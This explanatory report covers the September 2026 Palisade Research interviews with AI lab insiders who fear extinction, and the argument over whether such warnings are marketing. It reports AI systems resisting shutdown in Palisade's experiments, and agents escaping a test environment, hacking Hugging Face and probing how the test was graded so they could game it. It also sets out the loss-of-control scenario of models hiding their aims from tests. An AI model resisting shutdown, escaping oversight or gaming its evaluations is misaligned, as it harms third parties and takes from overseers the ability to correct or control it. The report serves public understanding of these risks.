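# AI lab researchers' claim that their fear of extinction is sincere, not marketing: the September 2026 Palisade videos

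## The labs, the fear and the alarm of September 2026

In late September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The interviewees said they feared AI could end humanity, and that this fear was sincere and not marketing. Leaders of AI companies have warned for years that their own technology could be catastrophic, and the interviewees were answering critics who have said for nearly as long that such warnings mostly make the technology look powerful.

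That quarrel tends to mix three questions that need different evidence: whether the people giving the warnings believe them, whether the warnings help their employers, and whether the warnings are true. A researcher can be sincere and wrong, and a sincere warning can still raise a company's valuation.

### What the researchers are afraid of

A frontier lab is a company building the most capable AI models. The relevant ones here are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Existential risk means the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, so a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important would also count. Insiders often summarise their view as "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of such a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people's guesses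 refer to literal extinction, while others' include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts his own number at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates this probability is making a wild guess.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Worry about it is older than the current companies' products. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* traces it to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among other sources. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

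Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors, with little human involvement. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

The fear of losing control starts with how AI is trained. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing the goals in directly, and this can leave it with aims slightly different from the ones they intended. In a weak system, people notice the difference and fix it. A system much more capable than its overseers might hide it by behaving well whenever it detected a test. It would have a reason to do this whatever its aims were, because it could not carry them out if people switched it off or retrained it. It would have the same reason to copy itself to other machines, gather resources and resist shutdown. Recursive self-improvement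 would leave people less time to solve the problem, since they could still be studying one generation of AI when its successor's successor was already running. Eventually nobody could correct or stop the system, and humans would survive only if its aims happened to leave room for them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, holds roughly this view. In remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without sturdier alignment, and that most people could then die.

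This is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and getting into real-world systems. A separate fear is that people will use powerful AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. Insiders often mention the two fears together, but the warnings of September 2026 were mainly about losing control.

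### Palisade Research

Palisade Research describes itself as a nonprofit that investigates the hacking abilities of AI and how controllable frontier models are. Its stated mission is to help people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, earlier helped build Anthropic's information security programme.

The organisation is best known for experiments on what it calls shutdown resistance. *All Compute Is Food*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ladish, describes the finding that language models sometimes disable the mechanism meant to switch them off so they can continue their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In February 2026 Palisade demonstrated the behaviour on a physical robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to permit shutdown made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate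 it. The experiments bear on one step in the argument above, from having a task to resisting interruption, and they involve systems that people can still switch off fairly easily.

Palisade also tries to persuade. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, *Help keep AI under human control*, the organisation said it was building a communications team to reach the public "through video and other media", alongside its briefings for policymakers. It then had about seven months of money left, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making body, had offered to match donations up to $1,133,000. Palisade's head of science communication, Petr Lebedev, used to write and direct for the popular YouTube channel Veritasium. The interviews therefore came from an organisation that already had a view about AI and had announced a plan to spread it. This is a reason not to treat the series as a neutral survey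 of lab staff, though it doesn't make the interviewees insincere.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, most of this was a subject for specialists. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. According to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models, which included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of the test's goal.

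Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before, without knowing who was behind it. It said an autonomous system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had run the attack from start to finish. Its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' main purpose was to find out how the test was graded so that they could outwit it.

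That motive doesn't resemble a plan to seize power, and the affair ended with a break-in at one company. But large numbers of agents left an environment that their developer had called tightly controlled, and they harmed a third party for the sake of a goal nobody would have endorsed on those terms. That is still very far from extinction, but the first part of the scenario had now happened.

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. At the end of July, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* lists Anthropic's chief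 executive, Dario Amodei, among those who called for a coordinated slowdown. In August, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. (A headline on Huamani's report wrongly put all three years at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months.) He was a rank-and-file employee, little known outside the field.

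He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In his telling, AI developers sincerely think their technology may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting readers to suspect one, and argued that executives in fact sounded calmer in the press than in private.

He did not blame the two labs equally. He said many people at OpenAI did not grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic did but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that might make American labs more willing to agree on a slower pace. He was hopeful about coordination in general but doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he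 thought stopping one might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they would stay quiet or use the moment to call for different conditions.

In interviews over the next few days, he added qualifications that were missing from the viral version. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level; International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces the exchange. He feared a system improving itself faster than people could supervise it. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

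Anthropic staff must stay six months before their shares become theirs to keep, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had nothing left to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. However, he still holds equity in OpenAI.

The resignation posts spread quickly, though exactly how quickly is unclear. Mills reported over 115 million views on the evening of 9 September. A day later, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of more than 150 million. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the other reports count views, and one person can account for several views.

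### The insiders who agreed

Coxon might have been dismissed as a departing employee with a grievance if current employees had not backed him. The most important was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was a probability above 10% over the following ten years. In the rest of his reply, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He too made an exception for current models, which he thought posed a low risk.

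Hubinger's reply mattered as much for who he was as for the number he gave. He works on the problem himself, and he publicly called it unsolved while his employer was preparing to sell shares. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, joined him, writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years.

Researchers at rival companies also agreed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected statements from Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind, as well as from more Anthropic staff and two researchers who had left big AI labs. Christiano, whom OpenAI had just appointed to its nonprofit board, wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable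 level. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes him alongside Anthropic's response that it had always been open about both "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks".

Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the alarm as a "doom loop". According to Axios, many people read Hubinger's post as either a disastrous slip or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Some members of both parties in Washington took the warnings more or less at face value. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists.

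Palisade's interviews appeared three weeks after Coxon's posts, on a site called frominside.ai. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report of 29 September, presents them as an attempt to reach the public beyond social media. The interviews entered a dispute over whether insiders who talk about extinction mean it or are advertising for their employers, knowingly or not. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* notes that the site has a section on the suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

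## What the interviewees said, and how they were chosen

Palisade gave Reuters exclusive access to the videos on frominside.ai. Reuters' article, which The Jerusalem Post carried, describes the speakers as current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SMARTmania counts twelve speakers and adds Anthropic as an employer. Only one of the twelve, Palisade's head Jeffrey Ladish, ever worked at Anthropic, so both descriptions are fair.

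### The people on camera

Press coverage identifies at least six of the twelve:

| Speaker | Frontier lab | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Research scientist there |
| Mary Phuong | Google DeepMind | Researcher there |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | OpenAI | Alignment research engineer there |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, an AI nonprofit |
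| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI until 2024 | Former employee |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic until 2022 | Executive director of Palisade Research |

Three of these six are still employed by a lab. The Reuters article also quotes Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher who found the company increasingly siloed before she left in 2024, but it doesn't say she took part in the series. Jacob Coxon did not take part, since Ladish is the only speaker who used to work at Anthropic, but Palisade writes in the site's FAQ that it broadly agrees with Coxon.

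Nanda puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", and Irving compares the chance to a coin toss. Nanda gives a minimum, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict, but someone who believed the chance was 50% would be unlikely to describe it as "at least 10%". Both men mean literal extinction, not existential risk in the wider sense. Punto Informatico reports no timeframe for either estimate, whereas Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade and Evan Hubinger of the next ten years.

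Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence would have roughly the power of a god and that probably nobody would be controlling it, because nobody knows how. He thinks this is as dangerous as it sounds and that people must not let it happen. Ceron Uribe, who now works at OpenAI, describes the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants also complained that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than the people who urge caution.

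The interviewees agree much less about what to do. Punto Informatico complains that the interviews describe the danger well but offer no shared remedy, and that "AI safety" now covers both people who want to stop AI development and people who only want it to proceed more carefully. The complaint is reasonable, since Kokotajlo's position, taken literally, rules out building superintelligence without a means of control, while Ladish wants real government oversight of AI development.

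Irving wants the companies to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Irving told Reuters that the companies mean "don't speed up a lot". He thinks they could stop unilaterally, and that they exaggerate how far the race is a pure coordination problem, in which each company would gladly stop if its rivals did too.

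A current employee describes his own company's conduct as reckless, and a former employee says that the companies' favourite excuse is overstated. A press office is unlikely to have written either statement, which counts against the crude suspicion that the speakers were given a script. The videos could still work as marketing, because a viewer can accept every accusation of recklessness and still conclude that the labs are building something immensely powerful.

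### A denial without a quotation

According to the Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, employees said in the videos that their concerns about existential risk were sincere, not marketing. That sentence is the source of the claim most people now associate with the series, but it is a reporter's summary that doesn't quote or name any employee.

Coxon, by contrast, wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" under his own name, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, so anyone can check his exact words. He was also making a claim about other people, since the sentence before it was about what "the people building AI" believe. The paraphrase of the interviewees shows only that more than one of them said something a reporter could fairly summarise in those words. They may have been answering a direct question from Palisade, since the site has a section on the suspicion of marketing.

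The exact words would matter, because the summary combines two claims. The first is that the speaker's concern is sincere, which nobody is better placed to judge than the speaker. The second, that it is not marketing, is ambiguous. It could mean that the speaker isn't trying to promote the company, or that the warning doesn't in fact promote it. A research engineer has no special knowledge of whether the warning promotes the company, since that depends on how investors, customers and legislators react. The more careful form of the marketing charge is that extinction warnings promote AI companies whether or not the speakers mean them, so an employee's sincerity doesn't answer it.

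Reporters quote some of the speakers individually about their motives. Irving's remark is the clearest: "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct." He said this in an interview with Reuters, not in his video. He presents speaking out as a duty, and he seems to think his field has been too indirect until now. This fits Coxon's complaint that senior people soften their language in the press. The remark is still only Irving's own account of himself, and he no longer depended on a lab for his job when he gave it.

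Nanda and Ladish talked about motive in connection with their careers. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and Ladish says he left because AI needs government supervision. These answers are about where a worried person should work and don't address whether that person's warnings are good for business.

### Mary Phuong's answer

One speaker, Mary Phuong, addressed the suspicion directly. Asked about marketing, she said viewers should absolutely be wary of what she says because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico, which published her answer in Italian, called it the most honest one on the site and added that such an admission doesn't settle the matter but at least raises it openly.

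If viewers worry that people paid by a lab will say whatever suits the lab, an interviewee's denial can't settle the question, because she would deny it whether or not she was sincere. The denial works only for viewers who already trusted her and so didn't need it.

Phuong doesn't ask viewers for that trust. She points out that Google DeepMind pays her, which is true, easy to check and counts against her as a witness. She then gives the same advice a critic of the labs would. A viewer who follows it will ignore or at least discount her testimony and look for support in arguments that don't depend on who makes them, in experiments, or in the opinions of people with no stake. None of this makes her claims about AI more likely to be true, but she hasn't tried to settle the question with her own word, which can't settle it.

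Phuong's admission can't prove that she is sincere, and she didn't claim that it could. Admitting a weakness is an old way to win people over, and a clever spokesperson might do it on purpose. Phuong also probably had very little to lose by saying it.

The harder problem is that Phuong's advice doesn't tell viewers which way to correct for her pay. In most industries, one would expect a salary to push people to reassure the public. When a chemical company's employee says the plant is dangerous, listeners rightly give the statement extra weight because it goes against the company's interest. If AI works the same way, Phuong's pay is a reason to think she has understated her fear. Those who make the marketing charge believe that danger advertises AI's power, so a lab benefits when its staff sound frightened. If they are right, her pay is a reason to think she has overstated her fear. Both sides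 can agree with her whole answer and still adjust their beliefs in opposite directions. Whether the warnings help the companies has to be worked out separately, because an interviewee can't settle it by being candid.

Her warning also applies to other interviewees. Labs pay Nanda and Ceron Uribe too. Former staff can still have a financial interest in a lab if they keep their shares, as Coxon has kept his in OpenAI. Irving and Ladish now work for nonprofits concerned with AI, which find it easier to raise money when people are worried about AI.

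No single corrupt motive can explain what all the interviewees said. A desire to push up DeepMind's reputation might account for Nanda's remarks but could hardly account for Kokotajlo's. When witnesses with different interests tell the same story, that is normally a good reason to believe it, but not here, because somebody picked these witnesses for their story.

### Palisade's stake in the message

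Ladish is interviewed in the series, which his own organisation published. SMARTmania introduces him only as a former Anthropic employee, so a reader could easily count him as an independent voice from a third lab. He left Anthropic in 2022, four years before the interviews, and has spent much of the time since building an organisation around the view he expresses in them. None of the other eleven speakers is from Anthropic.

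That gap is awkward because Anthropic, with its stock market listing so close, was the company most exposed to the suspicion of fear marketing. The series contains almost no evidence on this, since Ladish left the company long before the planned listing. It mainly adds testimony from the other two companies, where fewer people had spoken up after Coxon resigned.

Ladish has been open about wanting to persuade people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he went to a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. He told the paper that he quit Anthropic to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. A couple of years after founding Palisade, he decided that the field now had plenty of such research but lacked people who could explain it to everyone else. Frominside.ai is consistent with that conclusion.

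In its fundraising appeal, Palisade Research said that it regularly advises Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology industry, before interviews and media appearances. It also helped Nate Soares prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the same appeal, Palisade described its own shutdown experiments as a compelling, concrete example of the control problem and stressed how useful they were in discussions with policymakers. Palisade therefore knows how a good interview should look, but this is no evidence that it coached the twelve people in the videos. Several of them had argued about AI risk in public for years before Palisade filmed them.

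Palisade's interests differ from a lab's. It has no AI model to sell and gains nothing from a higher valuation for OpenAI or Google, so it would be a strange partner for speakers who wanted to enrich AI companies. It gains when people believe that AI is dangerous and that something must be done, because convincing them is its mission and what its donors pay for. The more reasonable worry is that a group with a settled view will choose interviewees, film and edit in ways that favour that view, perhaps without noticing. This bias would affect who appears, how many people appear, and which of their sentences viewers hear.

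### Who got in front of the camera

According to SMARTmania's summary of the site's FAQ, Palisade says the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

Each step produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people heard from differ from those not heard from. A nonprofit that works on loss of control will mostly know lab employees who care about the issue. Among those it asks, people who find the subject overblown have little reason to agree to be filmed. Safety staff are also overrepresented. Their opinion carries some weight because they look most closely at how models misbehave, but many of them presumably chose the work because they were already worried.

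Viewers can learn little about the labs as a whole from the finished series. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom fear extinction, and that Palisade's contacts and people's willingness to talk bring in ten of those 50 and two of the other 950. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 fear extinction, and the series again includes ten of them and two of the rest. Viewers would see ten alarmed speakers out of twelve in both cases, but a frightened employee was about 95 times as likely as an unworried one to end up on camera in the first case and only five times as likely in the second. Nobody knows the real ratio, so viewers can't work out the share of worried staff from the videos.

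Employers may have kept some frightened people out of the series. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that interviews like these tend to feature former employees because labs discourage current ones from talking. He says the discouragement is mostly cultural, though staff sometimes lack permission, and he thinks the problem is worst at Anthropic. If he is right, the recruitment ratio is lower than Palisade's methods alone would suggest.

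Mowshowitz takes this discouragement as strong evidence against the marketing charge. If companies wanted to spread fear of their own products, he argues, they would hardly stop their staff from spreading it, and the most worried employees wouldn't keep having to resign to speak. The argument has some force, but it depends on how firm the discouragement is. Hubinger and Samuel Marks had both posted about extinction under their own names while working at Anthropic, and at least three of Palisade's speakers went on camera while employed at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company might also restrict what engineers say because it prefers its executives to deliver the message, in words its lawyers have reviewed, so silence among staff doesn't show whether the company dislikes the message or likes it and wants to control it.

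Twelve hand-picked people can still refute some claims that begin with "nobody" or "only". If a critic says that nobody at a lab will talk about extinction on the record, a single video of Nanda refutes the claim, whether or not Nanda is sincere. If the critic says that only people who have left will talk, Phuong and Ceron Uribe are counterexamples. The claim that nobody inside the labs really believes the warnings is harder to refute, because a video counts against it only if the speaker is sincere, and that is what the critic disputes. The interviews can't settle claims about "most" or "few" researchers, and doubling their number wouldn't help if Palisade found the new people in the same way.

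SMARTmania reports that Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had so far published twelve. The other ten may have been delayed by slow editing, or by speakers who were waiting for an employer's approval or had second thoughts. Palisade may also have published the most striking interviews first, as most publishers would. If the speakers in the remaining ten are much calmer, the first twelve exaggerated the mood even among Palisade's own contacts. Finding them just as alarmed would remove that suspicion, but it wouldn't show what people Palisade never approached think.

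## The charge that extinction warnings are marketing

The charge that extinction warnings are marketing contains at least five claims, and proof that a speaker is sincere would refute only one. A few critics suspect the speakers of pretending to be afraid. Most of those who wrote at length in September and October 2026 accept that the speakers are frightened, but object to the warnings' effects once newspapers print them.

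| Claim | Mechanism | If the speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| The speakers don't believe what they say | They use fear deliberately to promote a company or a cause | The claim is false of that speaker |
| A warning advertises the product's power | Investors and customers infer ability from danger | The claim can still be true |
| A warning leads to rules that favour incumbents | Legislators impose costs that only large companies can bear | The claim can still be true |
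| A warning draws attention from present harms | Reporters, funders and legislators have limited time | The claim can still be true |
| The industry has come to believe its own myth | Insiders absorb the story they tell about their own work | This is what the claim predicts |

### GPT-2, criti-hype and Mythos

Critics' favourite early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because the model wrote such convincing fake news. By that August, some AI researchers were already calling this a publicity stunt, while others called it a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI released the model in stages. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that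 the only result of the release was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. In July 2026 the computer scientist John Thickstun cited GPT-2 when he questioned OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. In the excerpt in AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, he argues that investors take OpenAI's talk of danger as a sign of power.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is weaker evidence of marketing than critics suggest. When the feared harm hasn't come, an unnecessary precaution looks the same as a stunt. And OpenAI was worried about fake news and abuse, which are far less serious than human extinction. The case does show that a company can get a great deal of attention by announcing that it has built something too dangerous to release.

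In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype", the word that critics of extinction warnings now use. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks. Vinsel was targeting critics of technology, such as someone who warns that an app can control people's minds and so accepts and repeats its maker's boast. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as guest applied the idea to AI and admitted that the outlet's own technology desk was often fond of such warnings of doom.

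Writers have since applied the word to a different target. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that the industry uses to promote its own power. Richard Seymour uses it similarly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the fullest version of the charge to appear after Coxon's resignation. Palisade, which campaigns on the premise that the labs may build something of overwhelming power, fits Vinsel's original meaning better.

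In either meaning, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates, so anyone who uses the word has already judged the warning to be overstated. Seymour supports that judgment by arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its behaviour, but he thinks believers in the extinction scenario treat this description as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

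He is right that people slide from one to the other. But the scenario only needs a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles, whether or not it has an inner life. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's reading of the Hugging Face attack, which is that OpenAI had given its models tools and loosened their restrictions, so they did what it had set them up to do rather than rebelling. Even if nearly all of that is right, Hugging Face still suffered a break-in that OpenAI had not intended.

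The statements of 2023 turned a general complaint about technology hype into a specific complaint about extinction warnings. In March of that year, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, opens *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* with a description of that moment that readers could easily mistake for September 2026, with a frontier model misbehaving online, a race out of control and leading researchers asking for a moratorium. He adds that hundreds of billions of dollars were invested between the two alarms.

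In April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the accusation against a rival lab, Anthropic. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. It kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to a seller who tells people it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on them, then offers them a shelter for $100 million, but only if the seller picks them as customers.

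The joke gets the direction of the money wrong. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic was giving participants $100 million in credits to use Mythos and donating $4 million to open-source security. This wasn't pure charity, since free credits are also a good way to win customers. The Decoder thought a more important difference from GPT-2 was that Anthropic had evidence, namely thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Olson fairly complained that outsiders had no insight into the model itself, but the companies responsible for the software could check whether the vulnerabilities existed.

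Altman was an awkward person to make the accusation, because he competes with Anthropic and Olson quotes him saying "We face existential risk" in 2023. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was criticising the whole industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses. He could still be right about Anthropic, but the marketing charge can also serve the commercial interests of the company making it.

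### Speakers who are only pretending

Hardly anyone who has written about the warnings at length defends the crudest claim, that the speakers don't believe what they say. The writer Cory Doctorow comes fairly close. In an excerpt in FeedBagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism*, he calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". But he also says that he recognises kindred spirits among some of the worriers.

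The researcher Parker Thayer made the most detailed case for an organised campaign by examining how Coxon's posts spread. According to Tom Ough's *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), Thayer found that people already alarmed about AI amplified the posts in the first minutes, when X's algorithm is most sensitive. He linked these people to funding networks that include Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly finances. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic. Thayer concluded that he was watching the start of a sophisticated PR operation. Musk agreed and called it a "psy op".

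The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered to match donations to Palisade, so some of the funding behind the videos may have come indirectly from an Anthropic investor. But Thayer's evidence is about who spread a message, and people can organise to spread something they believe. The campaign he described would also be strange marketing, because he thought its aim was to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", which would be very bad for anyone holding Anthropic shares.

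*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the same accusation against Musk, whose critics said he talked about AI risk to win the technical race or increase sales. The survey replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone argued that he was trying to win the race. This is a reasonable answer to critics who think he made up his fear, but it doesn't rebut the claim that his fear was good for business.

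Executives are more likely than researchers to be pretending, since they decide what a company announces and when. Olson's examples are Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who used to lead consumer AI at Microsoft, and she doesn't mention research engineers. Even if Neel Nanda could prove that he means what he says, that wouldn't weaken the case against the executives.

### Danger as an advertisement

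Serazio quotes Coxon's claim that the warning is not a marketing stunt and replies that a statement can be both alarm and advertising. He argues that companies hoping to be among the most valuable in history have to sell something of historic power to justify the investment, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Customers may also reasonably suppose that such a technology can handle everyday tasks like email. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not", so the speaker's denial doesn't answer his charge.

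The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue agents and the end of civilisation generate press and impress potential investors. The full headline adds that the industry's motive is to fill its pockets, which suggests a plan, but the stories would have the same effect without one.

Most industries couldn't market a product by warning that it is dangerous. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport tries to show how absurd the labs sound by imagining Ford publishing a slick report to say that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The claim that the labs' warnings are advertising depends on a difference between trucks and AI. A truck that catches fire is no better at carrying things, but an AI capable of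 outwitting its overseers could presumably do a great deal of paid work, so the alarming ability and the valuable one are largely the same.

Warning about extinction isn't entirely the same as advertising a product. Businesses want a system that is clever and obedient, and people like Evan Hubinger are warning that nobody knows how to guarantee obedience. An investor who took him literally would have to consider that the product might become unsaleable or that a government might ban it. The warning works best as advertising if the audience believes that the system will be powerful but discounts the danger of losing control of it. Many investors plausibly react this way, but explaining how the advertising would work doesn't show that they do.

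Olson suggests a second way that warnings of catastrophe could work as marketing. She cites research going back to the 1940s which found that people who admit the weaknesses of their case are often more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. On this account, a lab that talks about catastrophe gains a reputation for honesty that extends to its other statements. Unlike the effect Serazio describes, this one would work even on someone who thought the catastrophe unlikely.

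Seymour adds a third. He says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, though he treats Hubinger's post as approved by Anthropic. He focuses on how the warning works as an argument for carrying on: if conscientious people don't build this technology, worse people will. "The risk is the justification", he writes. The more dangerous AI seems, the more important it becomes that the right company gets there first, and the more money that company can ask for. Unlike ordinary hype, the warning lets a safety-minded lab turn an objection to its product into a reason to finance it.

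Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* makes a related complaint. It argues that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people ask only how to build it and not whether to. The article grants that the insiders may believe what they say, but argues that this changes little. Its complaint is a fair account of the race argument but mostly wrong about the people who spoke up in September 2026. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary, Daniel Kokotajlo told Palisade that people must not let uncontrolled superintelligence happen, and Geoffrey Irving said that the companies could simply stop.

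Serazio's own research also complicates the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. When AI companies pay to address the general public, they seem to prefer reassuring, everyday themes to warnings of extinction. They may still hope that the warnings impress investors and legislators, who get their information more from newspapers than from television commercials.

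In each of these mechanisms, a sincere speaker is at least as useful to the company as an insincere one. A visibly frightened engineer is more convincing than a press release. If the advertising claim is true, the sincerity of Palisade's interviewees could be helping their employers.

### Rules that suit the incumbents

Regulatory capture is when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage. In the version Ough describes, which circulated after Coxon's resignation, public worry leads to demands for regulation, and the leading labs, which have the lobbyists and the technical staff, influence what the rules require. The rules then make it very expensive to experiment on new models, so well-funded companies pay and potential competitors give up. Jones says that people who hear the labs ask for regulation have begun to suspect this.

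Altman's attack on Anthropic included a milder form of the idea. He said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify doing so. He granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. The Mythos restriction shows how AI could be kept in fewer hands without legislation, since the partners who got early access included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. There was an obvious innocent reason to choose them, since a great many people depend on their software, but the restriction still gave giant companies a tool that smaller ones couldn't get.

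Whether a warning leads to regulatory capture depends on the resulting rule. Expensive testing or licensing requirements could protect OpenAI from start-ups, but the Sanders and Casar bill to suspend AI development would stop OpenAI first. Thayer and the critics who talk about capture can't both be right about the same law, since he expects it to destroy the industry and they expect it to protect the industry's leaders.

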